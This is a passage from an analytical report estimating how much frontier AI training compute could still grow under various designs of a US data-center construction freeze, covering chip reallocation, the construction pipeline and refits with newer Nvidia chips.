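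In ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site would perform 1.0 × 10^28 operations at full speed and 3.1 × 10^27 at 30 percent utilization.

The largest published estimate of training compute for a finished model is Epoch AI's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The 90-day run would use six times as much, or 2.6 doublings.

Utilization and number format can change the result a lot:

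| Assumption | Training compute in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 15 percent utilization | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 |
| BF16, 30 percent utilization | 3.1 × 10^27 | 6 |
| BF16, 40 percent utilization | 4.1 × 10^27 | 8 |
| 8-bit format, 30 percent utilization | 6.1 × 10^27 | 12 |

Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for ordinary training on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and AI 2027 assumes 40 percent. Blackwell chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in BF16, and some developers train in 8-bit, but only one model in Denain and Wu's sample was trained that way.

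A developer that shifts toward reinforcement learning would get fewer operations from the same data center, although those operations may improve the model more. The model spends much of this training generating its own attempts at tasks, which leaves chips idle while they wait for data from memory. Denain and Wu put utilization during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another. At 5 percent, 90 days of training on all of Colossus 2 would use only about as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

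### What moving chips to training would cost

SpaceXAI could not do this run immediately because it is renting part of the site to a competitor. By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI). The deal has since grown, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could therefore have its chips back by the middle of 2027, but it would give up as much as $9 billion in rent during a 90-day run.

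Contracts like this determine which company has a chip, but have much less effect on how the company uses it. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and uses it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It would not need a landlord's permission to move chips from serving customers to a training run.

Anthropic could shut off its paying users for only a short time, even with the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September 2026, because it needs their money to meet its commitments. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according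 to CNN Chile. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Some of the largest contracts, including those with Google and Amazon, require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips.

Anthropic would gain little R&D compute by diverting chips from customers. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving them. If it had turned off Claude for everyone outside the company and given those chips to R&D, its R&D compute would have grown by about half, or 0.6 of a doubling, and it would have lost $16 billion in revenue. It could redirect much more compute to frontier training from the experiments and internal use within R&D.

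Anthropic's figures are also some evidence on Rajan's prediction that scarcity would push compute toward customers and away from new models. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, but its serving share fell from 44 percent to 27 percent while its R&D share rose. This is one company in a year when investors were eager to fund it, and cheaper serving explains part of the shift. Scarcity alone did not produce the effect Rajan predicted in this case, but a freeze that frightened investors still could.

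The value of experiments is harder to estimate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many a large run needs. Developers test new designs at small scale first, since a mistake found in the third month of a run on half a million GPUs is very expensive. A developer that stopped all experiments for 90 days would lose about a quarter of a year's research, and its next model would be worse. MiniMax's higher share suggests that a company copying proven methods can use less compute for exploration. Denain and Wu found some support for this, but Z.ai is also a follower, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Companies at the frontier may also have no one to copy.

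Some chips are also unsuitable for a given training run because of their type or location. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's GPUs. Code written for one of these families generally needs changes to run on another, so a single run usually stays within one family. Epoch AI cautions that equal numbers of H100-equivalents can perform differently because chips differ in memory, bandwidth and software, although it considers the conversion most accurate for training. A developer's chips are also spread across many data centers, and a run that needs more than one site depends on techniques for training across distance.

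Renting someone else's machines avoids some of these losses. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its total, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts (Rijo). It got the machines within months, so most of them must already have been in service or nearly so. Under a construction freeze, a developer could do the same for as long as it could afford the higher prices.

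Compute that one developer rents is unavailable to others. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent early in 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The two companies had an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that their share starts at 20 percent and grows by about a third each year, reaching about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If a freeze stopped total compute from growing, they could grow only by taking compute from other users, including Google and Meta, which own their chips and earn large profits from using them to rank advertisements.

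### How many doublings the stock could hold

The table applies the same assumptions (90 days, BF16, 30 percent utilization) to larger pools of chips. The table uses the December 2025 estimates for every pool except Colossus 2.

| Chips used for one 90-day run | H100-equivalents | Training compute | Doublings above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's | 0.87 million | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1.3 million | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2.6 |
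| All of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 4.0 × 10^27 | 3.0 |
| All five developers' | 6.1 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 4.8 |
| All chips operating worldwide | 16 million | 3.7 × 10^28 | 6.2 |

The last two rows are upper limits that no one could reach, because five rivals will not pool their machines and no company could rent all the machines in the world. The first row is the most realistic, since OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, but it still assumes that the developer runs no experiments for three months.

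Two corrections have opposite effects. OpenAI now has more chips than it did in December 2025. If its capacity did grow fourfold in 2026, the first row rises by two doublings, to four.

Grok 4 is also an old reference point, but no estimate of training compute has been published for the largest models of 2026. Fithian guessed that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If it used 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for five months at 30 percent utilization, the run took about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4, and three doublings remain instead of four. If instead the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, they now take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and less than one doubling remains.

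Fithian's guess is the more direct evidence, but he gave the chip count as a minimum, so the true figure may well lie in between. For a developer as large as OpenAI, two doublings is a reasonable central estimate, with an error of at least one doubling either way. Two doublings would keep the largest run growing at its old pace of fivefold a year for about ten months. The developer could do this only once, and it would have to give up most of its experiments during the run.

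## Project records on what is already permitted or being built

A developer can move its existing chips to its largest training run only once. After that, further growth depends mostly on better chips and new IT power, and a great deal of new IT power is already in development. How much of it would open under a freeze depends on how far along each project is when the freeze takes effect. The best records of project progress come from private firms, most of which sell the data.

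### From announcement to energized hall

Announcing a data center costs almost nothing, and announced projects may not be built as planned. The Economist's *The war on data centres is a bit fake* reports that in February 2026 the television investor Kevin O'Leary announced one of the world's biggest projects, in Utah, which one analyst called "vapourware". O'Leary later agreed to scale it back. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 5 GW campus called Data City that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. The developer did not say whether the 300 MW referred to IT or facility power.

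A project becomes more credible as the developer secures land, permits from local and state authorities, and power from a utility or on-site generators. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis take a project seriously once it has at least two of the three. Deposits on equipment are another good sign, since suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly want 10 to 15 percent in advance.

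Crews then clear the ground and pour foundations. Vertical construction starts when the frame of the building goes up. Once the roof is on, workers install the electrical gear, pipes and chillers, and test them. The hall is energized when power reaches it, and chips can run only after that.

A large site takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Inexperienced developers often expect to go faster. DataOne, which is building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but the cooling and electrical work was slower, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months.

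The stages before construction take longer than construction itself. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center, and that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A freeze on approvals would therefore mostly affect data centers that would open years from now, while a halt to construction would affect those due within about 18 months.

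A single project can be at several stages at once. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus by September, while work continued on the other two. At Project Jupiter, an OpenAI campus in New Mexico, most of the site is under construction, but the state has not yet granted the air permit for the gas plant that would power it. A freeze on new permits could leave that campus with finished buildings and no electricity.

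### Did half of 2026's data centers fall through?

In April, many news sites reported that about half of the US data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, under headlines such as TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. If that were true, US construction would already be stalling and much less would be left for a freeze to stop.

*Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported in February that Sightline Climate, a data firm, had found 5 GW under construction worldwide for 2026 and up to 11 GW with no sign of construction. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) gives the 16 GW total as a US figure, while Knuhtsen and colleagues give Sightline's US total as 12 GW. Most likely 16 GW is the world total and 12 GW is the US share. All of these figures are probably for facility power. Sightline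 said delays were far more common than cancellations. It had recorded only nine canceled projects and expected 2026 to be a record year for new capacity.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed much of what was being built. SemiAnalysis uses software trained on satellite images to detect construction, and it counted more than 5 GW being built in the United States by the two largest cloud companies alone, excluding what other developers were building for them. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that most projects with no sign of construction were speculative, and that a careful analyst would never have expected them in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects such projects in 2028 or later, if at all. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent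 for those they rent.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument, which defends a forecast it sells to technology companies, equipment makers and investors. Outsiders can't check its list of projects without paying. A forecast can also barely change for six months and still be wrong.

But other evidence supports SemiAnalysis on the undercount. Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add 18 GW in 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026), an automated news summary. That is more than everything on Sightline's list. According to the same summary, the 52 GW that Goldman expects in 2028 is over five times the additions of 2025. That implies about 10 GW in 2025 for the United States alone, whereas Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide. Utility Dive reports that BloombergNEF, another research firm, has admitted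 underestimating the capacity installed in 2025.

Both sides of the debate over data-center delays acknowledge that many projects run late. Sightline found that 26 percent of the capacity announced for 2025 was late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026) predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next one to two years would open on time. SemiAnalysis has also reported many delays and accepts that they are common among new developers. Most late projects still get built, but a delay can affect whether a freeze would stop them. If a hall's opening slipped from December 2026 to June 2027, a ban on all building work in early 2027 would stop it, but a freeze that exempted work in progress would not.

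### How much is under construction now

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a more detailed audit that SemiAnalysis published in October. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of IT power to come online in the United States in 2027. Of this, 22 GW was already under vertical construction, and developers had financed most of the other 16 GW. Cooling and other loads would add 20 to 50 percent, for a total of 46 to 57 GW of facility power.

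Cleanview, which tracks data centers and the power plants that serve them, analyzed the pipeline just after the November elections. It counted 56.7 GW under construction nationwide and 158.6 GW of planned data centers, or 41 percent of the US pipeline, in nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Because the 56.7 GW is a nationwide figure, it is not the part of the 158.6 GW that is safe from a pause. Cleanview sells subscriptions to its database and advertises them in the newsletter that carried the analysis.

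In November, the consultancy Rystad Energy counted 300 GW of facility power announced for 2027 through 2030 and forecast that developers would complete 121 GW of it. Rystad weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply, and gives speculative projects little or no weight. It says that about half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is under construction or has a roof, and that 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects to be completed still needs approval.

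The investment bank Jefferies is at the low end. In a June analysis, it considered 15 to 20 GW a year realistic and forecasts of 40 GW a year for 2027–28 unrealistic, according to a Russian-language summary in ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД, которые должны заработать в 2026*.

| Tracker, 2026 | Reported by | Kind of power | Capacity counted | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
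| Sightline, early in the year | Sims | Probably facility | Over 25 GW due in 2027 | Under 10 GW |
| Jefferies, June | ServerNews | Probably facility | Due in 2027–28 | As little as 20 percent |
| SemiAnalysis, October | Tom's Hardware | IT | 38 GW due in 2027 | 22 GW |
| Cleanview, November | Cleanview | Probably facility | Whole US pipeline | 56.7 GW |
| Rystad, November | Rystad Energy | Facility | 109 GW announced for 2027–28 | About half |
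| Goldman Sachs, November | HeadTopics | Probably facility | 52 GW due in 2028 | About half |

The figures differ partly because developers started a lot of work between February and November, and partly because the trackers disagree about which projects to count. That choice makes a large difference in Texas, where ERCOT has 474 GW of connection requests and record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. In April, when the queue was about 410 GW, SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of it as phantom demand. That leaves about 100 GW, close to the 88.4 GW that Cleanview lists for the state.

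BloombergNEF accounts for doubtful projects by applying historical build rates to the whole pipeline. Those rates could be too high now because first-time developers are behind most new projects, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

"Under construction" can also mean different things. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, broke ground in November 2025 on the first 50 MW of a campus it plans to expand to 1.2 GW, and by June the walls had not started to go up. One tracker could count the whole 1.2 GW as under construction and another only the 50 MW, while SemiAnalysis, which looks for vertical construction, would have counted none of it.

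Even so, the later counts roughly agree. Half of Rystad's 109 GW is about 55 GW, close to Cleanview's 56.7 GW. SemiAnalysis found 22 GW for 2027, which is 26 to 33 GW of facility power. Adding the half of Goldman's 2028 capacity that is under way gives 52 to 59 GW. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the definitions vary so much. But about 55 GW of facility power under construction in late 2026 is a reasonable working figure. It includes data centers for ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

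### What each design would let through

The table applies these counts to a national freeze that starts in early 2027 and lasts until at least 2030.

| Design | Facility power that could still open | When additions would run out |
|---|---|---|
| A. No new approvals | About 100 GW | 2029 or 2030 |
| B. No new starts | About 55 GW, perhaps as little as 35 GW | Mostly during 2028 |
| C. All building stops | Almost none after the rule takes effect | At once |
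| D. Building and upgrades both stop | Almost none, and existing halls keep their current servers | At once |

The figure for design A comes from Rystad's forecast. If 16 percent of the 121 GW still needs approval, a ban on new approvals would stop about 19 GW and let 102 GW go ahead. Wood Mackenzie, another consultancy, reached a similar total by a different method. *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (Data Centre & Network News, 2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie found 53 percent of projects past the permitting stage in early 2026. Those projects made up only 32 percent of the 331 GW that developers had disclosed, or 106 GW, probably of facility power, so larger projects are evidently further behind.

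Neither number is a firm minimum. Some approved projects will never find a customer. Some projects, like Project Jupiter, have one permit but are waiting for another, and design A could stop them too. But Rystad's 16 percent may apply only to the 72 GW it expects in 2027–28. Design A would then stop 12 GW in those years and an unknown amount later.

Design B would allow only projects already under construction. Rystad's "half" probably means half of the 109 GW that developers have announced for 2027–28. If it means half of the 72 GW that Rystad expects them to finish, design B would allow only 36 GW. Under either reading, about 45 to 65 GW of approved projects that nobody has started building could proceed under design A but not design B. The result also depends on whether starting one building counts as starting the whole campus. If it does, the start on Cloudburst's first 50 MW would allow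 the other 1,150 MW to proceed.

At Rystad's expected pace of about 36 GW a year, 55 GW would last about 18 months, to the middle of 2028. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the 2027–28 capacity past its planned year, so some new halls would still open in 2029. In October, SemiAnalysis expected another 16 GW of IT power to open in 2027 in buildings that were not yet under construction. Because builds take at least a year, developers need to have started most of it by the end of 2026 to meet that date. A freeze on new starts in early 2027 would therefore remove very little of that year's capacity.

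A halt would affect the 55 GW already under construction only if it stopped work in progress, as the federal bill would. At 36 GW a year, about 3 GW of facility power opens each month, so a law that took effect in July 2027 rather than January would come too late to stop about 18 GW more. Owners would also fight such a law harder than one that blocked only new projects. Axios puts the full cost of an average 62 MW site at $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion, which implies about $2 trillion for 55 GW, and owners have already spent part of that.

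Vantage Data Centers is building Stargate Frontier for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, a campus that would go ahead under designs A and B but not under C. In November the state permitted a gas plant there with 620 engines and 2.6 GW of generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs, so its facility power will be between 1.4 and 2.6 GW. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and Frontier would add about a quarter to a half of that amount. Cleanview finds that every planned project OpenAI has not begun is in a state whose new governor campaigned for a pause.

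### Rushing to beat the deadline

The counts above don't account for developers reacting to a coming freeze, as they already are in Texas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has said she lacks the power to stop data centers that already have permits. Approval by January 18 is therefore much more valuable to a developer than approval a week later.

Texas began approving on-site gas plants again in mid-November and approved about 5 GW within days, according to Cleanview. Data centers in the state now hold permits for about 26 GW of gas generation. Cleanview expects another 4 to 8 GW before the handover, with the high end depending on a December 16 vote on a plant Chevron wants to build for Microsoft. A slightly earlier Cleanview count, in The Crude Life's *Texas Restarts Data Center Permitting*, had 24 GW permitted, 38 applications pending and 6 to 10 GW still possible.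 These figures are for generating capacity, which usually exceeds a data center's load, so they don't convert directly into facility or IT power.

Rystad also expects developers with no immediate need for a stormwater permit to apply early, because the permit would let them clear land before a new pause. Air permits are harder to rush because they take longer to issue than the two months between the end of Abbott's pause and Hinojosa's inauguration. The plants approved in November must therefore have been well advanced in the process before the pause began. Developers can't avoid the problem by having another company build the power plant, because Abbott's pause covered all permits related to data centers, including those of separate firms that supply on-site power, according to Mondaq's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ To Pause All Permit Issuance For Data Center* (2026).

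Rystad estimated how much Texas capacity a new pause would delay, counting a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late:

| What happens in Texas | Facility power delayed |
|---|---|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| Pause from January 19 until new rules take effect in September 2027 | About 3 GW, or as little as 1.5 GW if developers file early |
| Same pause, but agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals instead of two | About 7 GW |
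| Pauses last another year | Over 10 GW |

Even in the last case, Rystad expects US capacity to reach 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, and it expects most of the delayed projects to open by the end of 2030. That would be a temporary delay, the weakest kind of cap. But the shortfall grows faster than the length of the pause. A pause of about eight months reduces capacity by 3 GW, and one more year reduces it by at least another 7 GW. Developers can absorb a short pause more easily than a long one because many projects have time to spare before they need their next permit.

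A national freeze would probably set off a larger rush, because Congress would debate it for months. Developers' cheapest response would depend on the design. Under design A, they would file for every permit they could, including for sites they might never use. Under design B, they would break ground early, since a foundation costs little compared with a finished campus. Under design C, they could only finish sooner, and suppliers limit how much faster they can build. Most large electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and several major manufacturers have already sold the output of their main production lines for the next three to four years.

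Some grid-connection rules limit this kind of rush. From January, Virginia will require new data centers to commit to 14 years of service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, so reserving 1 GW could tie up $1.5 billion. Rystad thinks such terms will do more lasting damage to speculative projects than temporary pauses will. The terms would do little to stop OpenAI or Google from reserving power they intend to use.

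### Why local pauses say little about a national halt

Local opposition has delayed very little capacity so far. SemiAnalysis audited more than 300 local moratoria in October and found about 21 GW of planned data centers in the affected areas. It expected the moratoria to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW. Most of the moratoria did not cover a project's site or permit, or did not overlap with its timeline. The audit did not include the state review pause in Texas.

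The local votes in November, nearly all of which went against data centers, also affected little capacity directly. Cleanview counts at least 1.6 to 1.9 GW affected among projects with a reported size, including 1.4 GW at Meta's campus in Piqua, Ohio. Rystad thinks local bans in Ohio could block about 1 GW if they apply to approved projects.

SemiAnalysis's result roughly matches the approval figures. Its 2.3 GW is 11 percent of the capacity in moratorium areas, and according to Rystad, 16 percent of expected capacity still needs approval. Most local moratoria resemble design A, so they can stop only projects without permits. The places that pass them also tend to have little to stop. Four Indiana counties that had enacted moratoria by April contained no data centers, and Maine, where the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned.

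Developers facing a local ban can often build elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that hold land in several places, withdraw a proposal before a formal vote so that other counties can't point to a rejection, and then file again in a friendlier county. The developer abandons the original site but still gets its capacity. A national freeze would remove that option inside the United States, so the gigawatts that moved between counties under local bans cannot be used to estimate how many a national freeze would stop.

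The audits therefore support only the narrow conclusion that scattered bans on approvals have barely slowed construction. They do not test a rule that stops work in progress, because no local moratorium in them did that on a large scale. The closest case is Project Jupiter, where the obstacle was a series of separate refusals. The developers first planned two gas plants, each designed to stay just under the pollution threshold that triggers stricter federal review. New Mexico's regulators found the limits unenforceable, and the project drew about 7,155 public comments. In March the state land office refused the gas supply pipeline a route across state land. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit far less pollution but still depend on that pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, while Oracle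 told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

That delay of about two years affected a well-funded project for one of the largest AI developers, with construction already under way. The project had land, money and building permits but still needed gas. A freeze on "new" construction could therefore delay more of the 55 GW than its wording suggests if it also withheld power approvals from unfinished campuses.

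## Engineering evidence on denser chips in existing halls

A data-center owner who can't get more power can still do more computing by replacing old chips with new ones that perform more operations per joule. Of the four freeze designs, only design D, which bans upgrades as well as construction, would clearly prevent this. The gain depends on how fast chips improve and whether older halls can power and cool the new ones.

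### Performance per watt at a constant number format

Chipmakers often quote performance gains that combine better hardware with a switch to lower-precision numbers. Chips usually run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so comparing an old chip in 16-bit with a new one in 8-bit doubles the apparent improvement. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, mixes formats in this way and gives a rate of improvement nearly double their own estimate.

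Moving to 8-bit raises training compute, which counts every operation regardless of format. But an H100 can also run in 8-bit, so a developer can make that switch without replacing chips. The gain from a retrofit is therefore the increase in compute when the old and new chips use the same format.

For 16-bit arithmetic, estimates of the yearly gain in energy efficiency range from about 30 to 55 percent. The highest comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who studied the fastest Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025. During that period Nvidia made two improvements that can't be repeated. It added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and, a year later, circuits for the matrix multiplications that make up most AI work. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, shows how much such steps matter. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 used 14.14 joules per trillion operations, the A100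 of 2020 used 1.28, and the B200 of 2024, a Blackwell chip, used 0.44. Efficiency rose about elevenfold in the first four years and about threefold in the next four, when the yearly gain was about 31 percent.

Other evidence mostly supports the slower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of leading machines improved by 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, mainly because their owners adopted new chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two inconsistent rates: a gain of 40 percent a year, which would double efficiency in about two years, and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is a gain of only 29 percent a year.

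Google's chips have improved unevenly in performance per watt. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report a 30-fold gain in peak performance per watt between 2017 and 2025, but they compare BF16 on the oldest chip with 8-bit on the newest. Using BF16 for both, their figures give a gain of about 15-fold, or 40 percent a year. The last step, from the TPU v5p of 2023 to Ironwood, the seventh generation, brought a nearly threefold gain, while the step before it added less than 10 percent.

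On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 30 to 40 percent a year accounts for only about a fifth of the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute, and for a small part of the growth in chip supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and most of that growth needed more electricity.

### A 100 MW hall, refitted twice

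Suppose the owner of a hall with 100 MW of IT power, full of H100 servers, refits it with Blackwell racks and later with racks of Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server. A Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs draws about 130 kilowatts. Nvidia counts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site.

| Hardware | GPUs in the hall | Operations a second, BF16 | Operations a second, 8-bit |
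|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 77,000 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 55,000 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Rubin (2026) | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^20 |

Replacing the hall's H100s with Blackwell chips multiplies its output by 1.8 in both BF16 and 8-bit formats. Replacing them with Rubin chips multiplies it by 2.1 in BF16 and about 4.5 in 8-bit. Over the four years between the H100 and Rubin, output grows 20 percent a year in BF16 and 46 percent in 8-bit.

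Rubin's two results differ so much because Nvidia designed it for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix circuits for these formats but not for BF16, expecting most training to move away from BF16. A Rubin GPU does 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations as a Blackwell but only 1.6 times as many in BF16. It can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for a Blackwell, so it gains almost nothing in BF16 operations per watt.

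The Rubin row is the least certain. Nvidia doesn't say whether its 100 MW is IT or facility power. If it is facility power with a 25 percent overhead, a hall with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 50,000 Rubin GPUs. But the count relies on Nvidia's MaxLPS power-management technology. The company says MaxLPS lets operators install up to 40 percent more GPUs in the same power budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. Without it, the number could be as low as 29,000. The BF16 gain over the H100 hall is therefore between 1.5 and 2.6.

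Even the better results are modest compared with the growth of frontier training compute. At fivefold growth a year, a 2.1-fold gain equals five or six months of growth, and a 4.5-fold gain equals about eleven months. An owner can make this gain only once per hall before the next generation of chips arrives. Many of the largest AI halls have already moved past the H100. A site full of Blackwells, as the earlier calculation assumed for Colossus 2, would gain about one month of growth from switching to Rubin in BF16 and seven months in 8-bit.

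Peak speed is an imperfect guide to how much useful work a chip does. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt grew by only 19 percent a year, so newer chips spend more time waiting for data. Rubin partly reverses this, with about 2.8 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth. Nvidia, which sells both chips, projects that training a very large model would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs, which would be close to a threefold gain per watt.

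The extra bandwidth should help most with reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, compared Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own Blackwell tests. Rubin generated about twice as much text per megawatt as Blackwell at up to 100 tokens (word fragments) a second per user, and about four times as much at 200. Developers producing training attempts in bulk can usually accept the slower speeds, so their gain would be about twofold. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's numbers, which came from a pre-production rack.

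### Getting new racks into an old hall

The new racks concentrate power in fewer places. 100 MW can power 10,000 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only about 770 Blackwell racks. Most of the floor would be empty, and each occupied spot would need 13 times as much power and cooling as before. A Rubin rack would draw about 180 kilowatts if Nvidia's 100 MW is IT power. According to Chu and colleagues, many data centers could not support 100 kilowatts in one rack when Blackwell came out, and Nvidia offered a lower-density version. Rubin's 72-GPU system has no such version, although Nvidia also plans smaller Rubin servers.

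The owner of an air-cooled hall has to add pipes, pumps and heat exchangers to bring liquid to each rack, and also has to keep the air conditioning. Nvidia says that air still removes about 20 percent of a Blackwell system's heat. For a 130-kilowatt rack, that is 26 kilowatts, more than twice the heat of an ordinary rack. Halls that already have liquid cooling need much less work. Google has used liquid cooling for all its training TPUs since 2018. Rubin keeps Blackwell's rack format, and Tom's Hardware judges in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* that the format can cool 1.8-kilowatt GPUs with minor changes.

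Better cooling can also release power for computing. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses an International Energy Agency breakdown in which computers take 56 percent of the electricity in colocation data centers, which rent space to many companies, and cooling and losses take the rest. Nvidia puts the overhead of Blackwell systems at about 25 percent of IT power, so computers would get about 80 percent of the electricity. A site with 100 MW of facility power could go from 56 to 80 MW of IT power on the same grid connection, a 43 percent increase before any gain from better chips. The largest cloud companies waste less power in their own halls and would gain less.

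Floor strength can also be a problem. A Blackwell rack weighs about 1.4 metric tons and stands on well under a square meter. Many older halls have raised floors designed for lighter cabinets, so the owner would have to reinforce the floor or stand the racks on the concrete slab underneath.

The total electrical supply can stay the same, but workers must replace many small circuits inside the hall with a few large ones. Halls that can take Blackwell or Rubin may need another, much bigger electrical refit for later generations. Song and colleagues calculate that a rack drawing 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes at the 48 volts common inside racks today, which is why the industry is moving to 800-volt direct current. Training also makes a site's power draw rise and fall sharply, because thousands of GPUs work in step. A utility that approved a steady cloud load might ask for batteries or other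 equipment to smooth the swings.

A hall does no computing while it is closed for refitting, and the new chips need time to make up the lost operations. If the work takes six months, a hall going from H100s to Rubin, at 2.1 times the output, would make them up about five and a half months after reopening. Going from Blackwell to Rubin, that would take more than three years in BF16 and about four months in 8-bit. Owners can shorten the closure by refitting one row at a time. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips, but since TPU v4 it has put each 64-chip rack into service as soon as it was ready (Jouppi and colleagues).

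Replacing chips that still work is expensive. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, the 77,000 GPUs in the example cost about $2.6 billion. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running a GPU at $3.57 an hour for Rubin and $1.84 for Blackwell, which comes to about $1.25 billion a year for 40,000 Rubins. At those rates, each BF16 operation costs about a fifth more on Rubin than on Blackwell, while each 8-bit operation costs about 45 percent less. An owner who still trains in BF16 would have little reason to replace Blackwells with Rubins.

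The case for replacing H100s is stronger. Epoch AI found that a leading chip remains in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, and the H100 is now about that old. Owners usually keep such chips running on other work in one hall and install new ones in another. Under a construction freeze they would have no new hall, so each old chip would take up power that a better one could use. This would push owners to scrap working chips sooner than they do now.

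### Retrofit records

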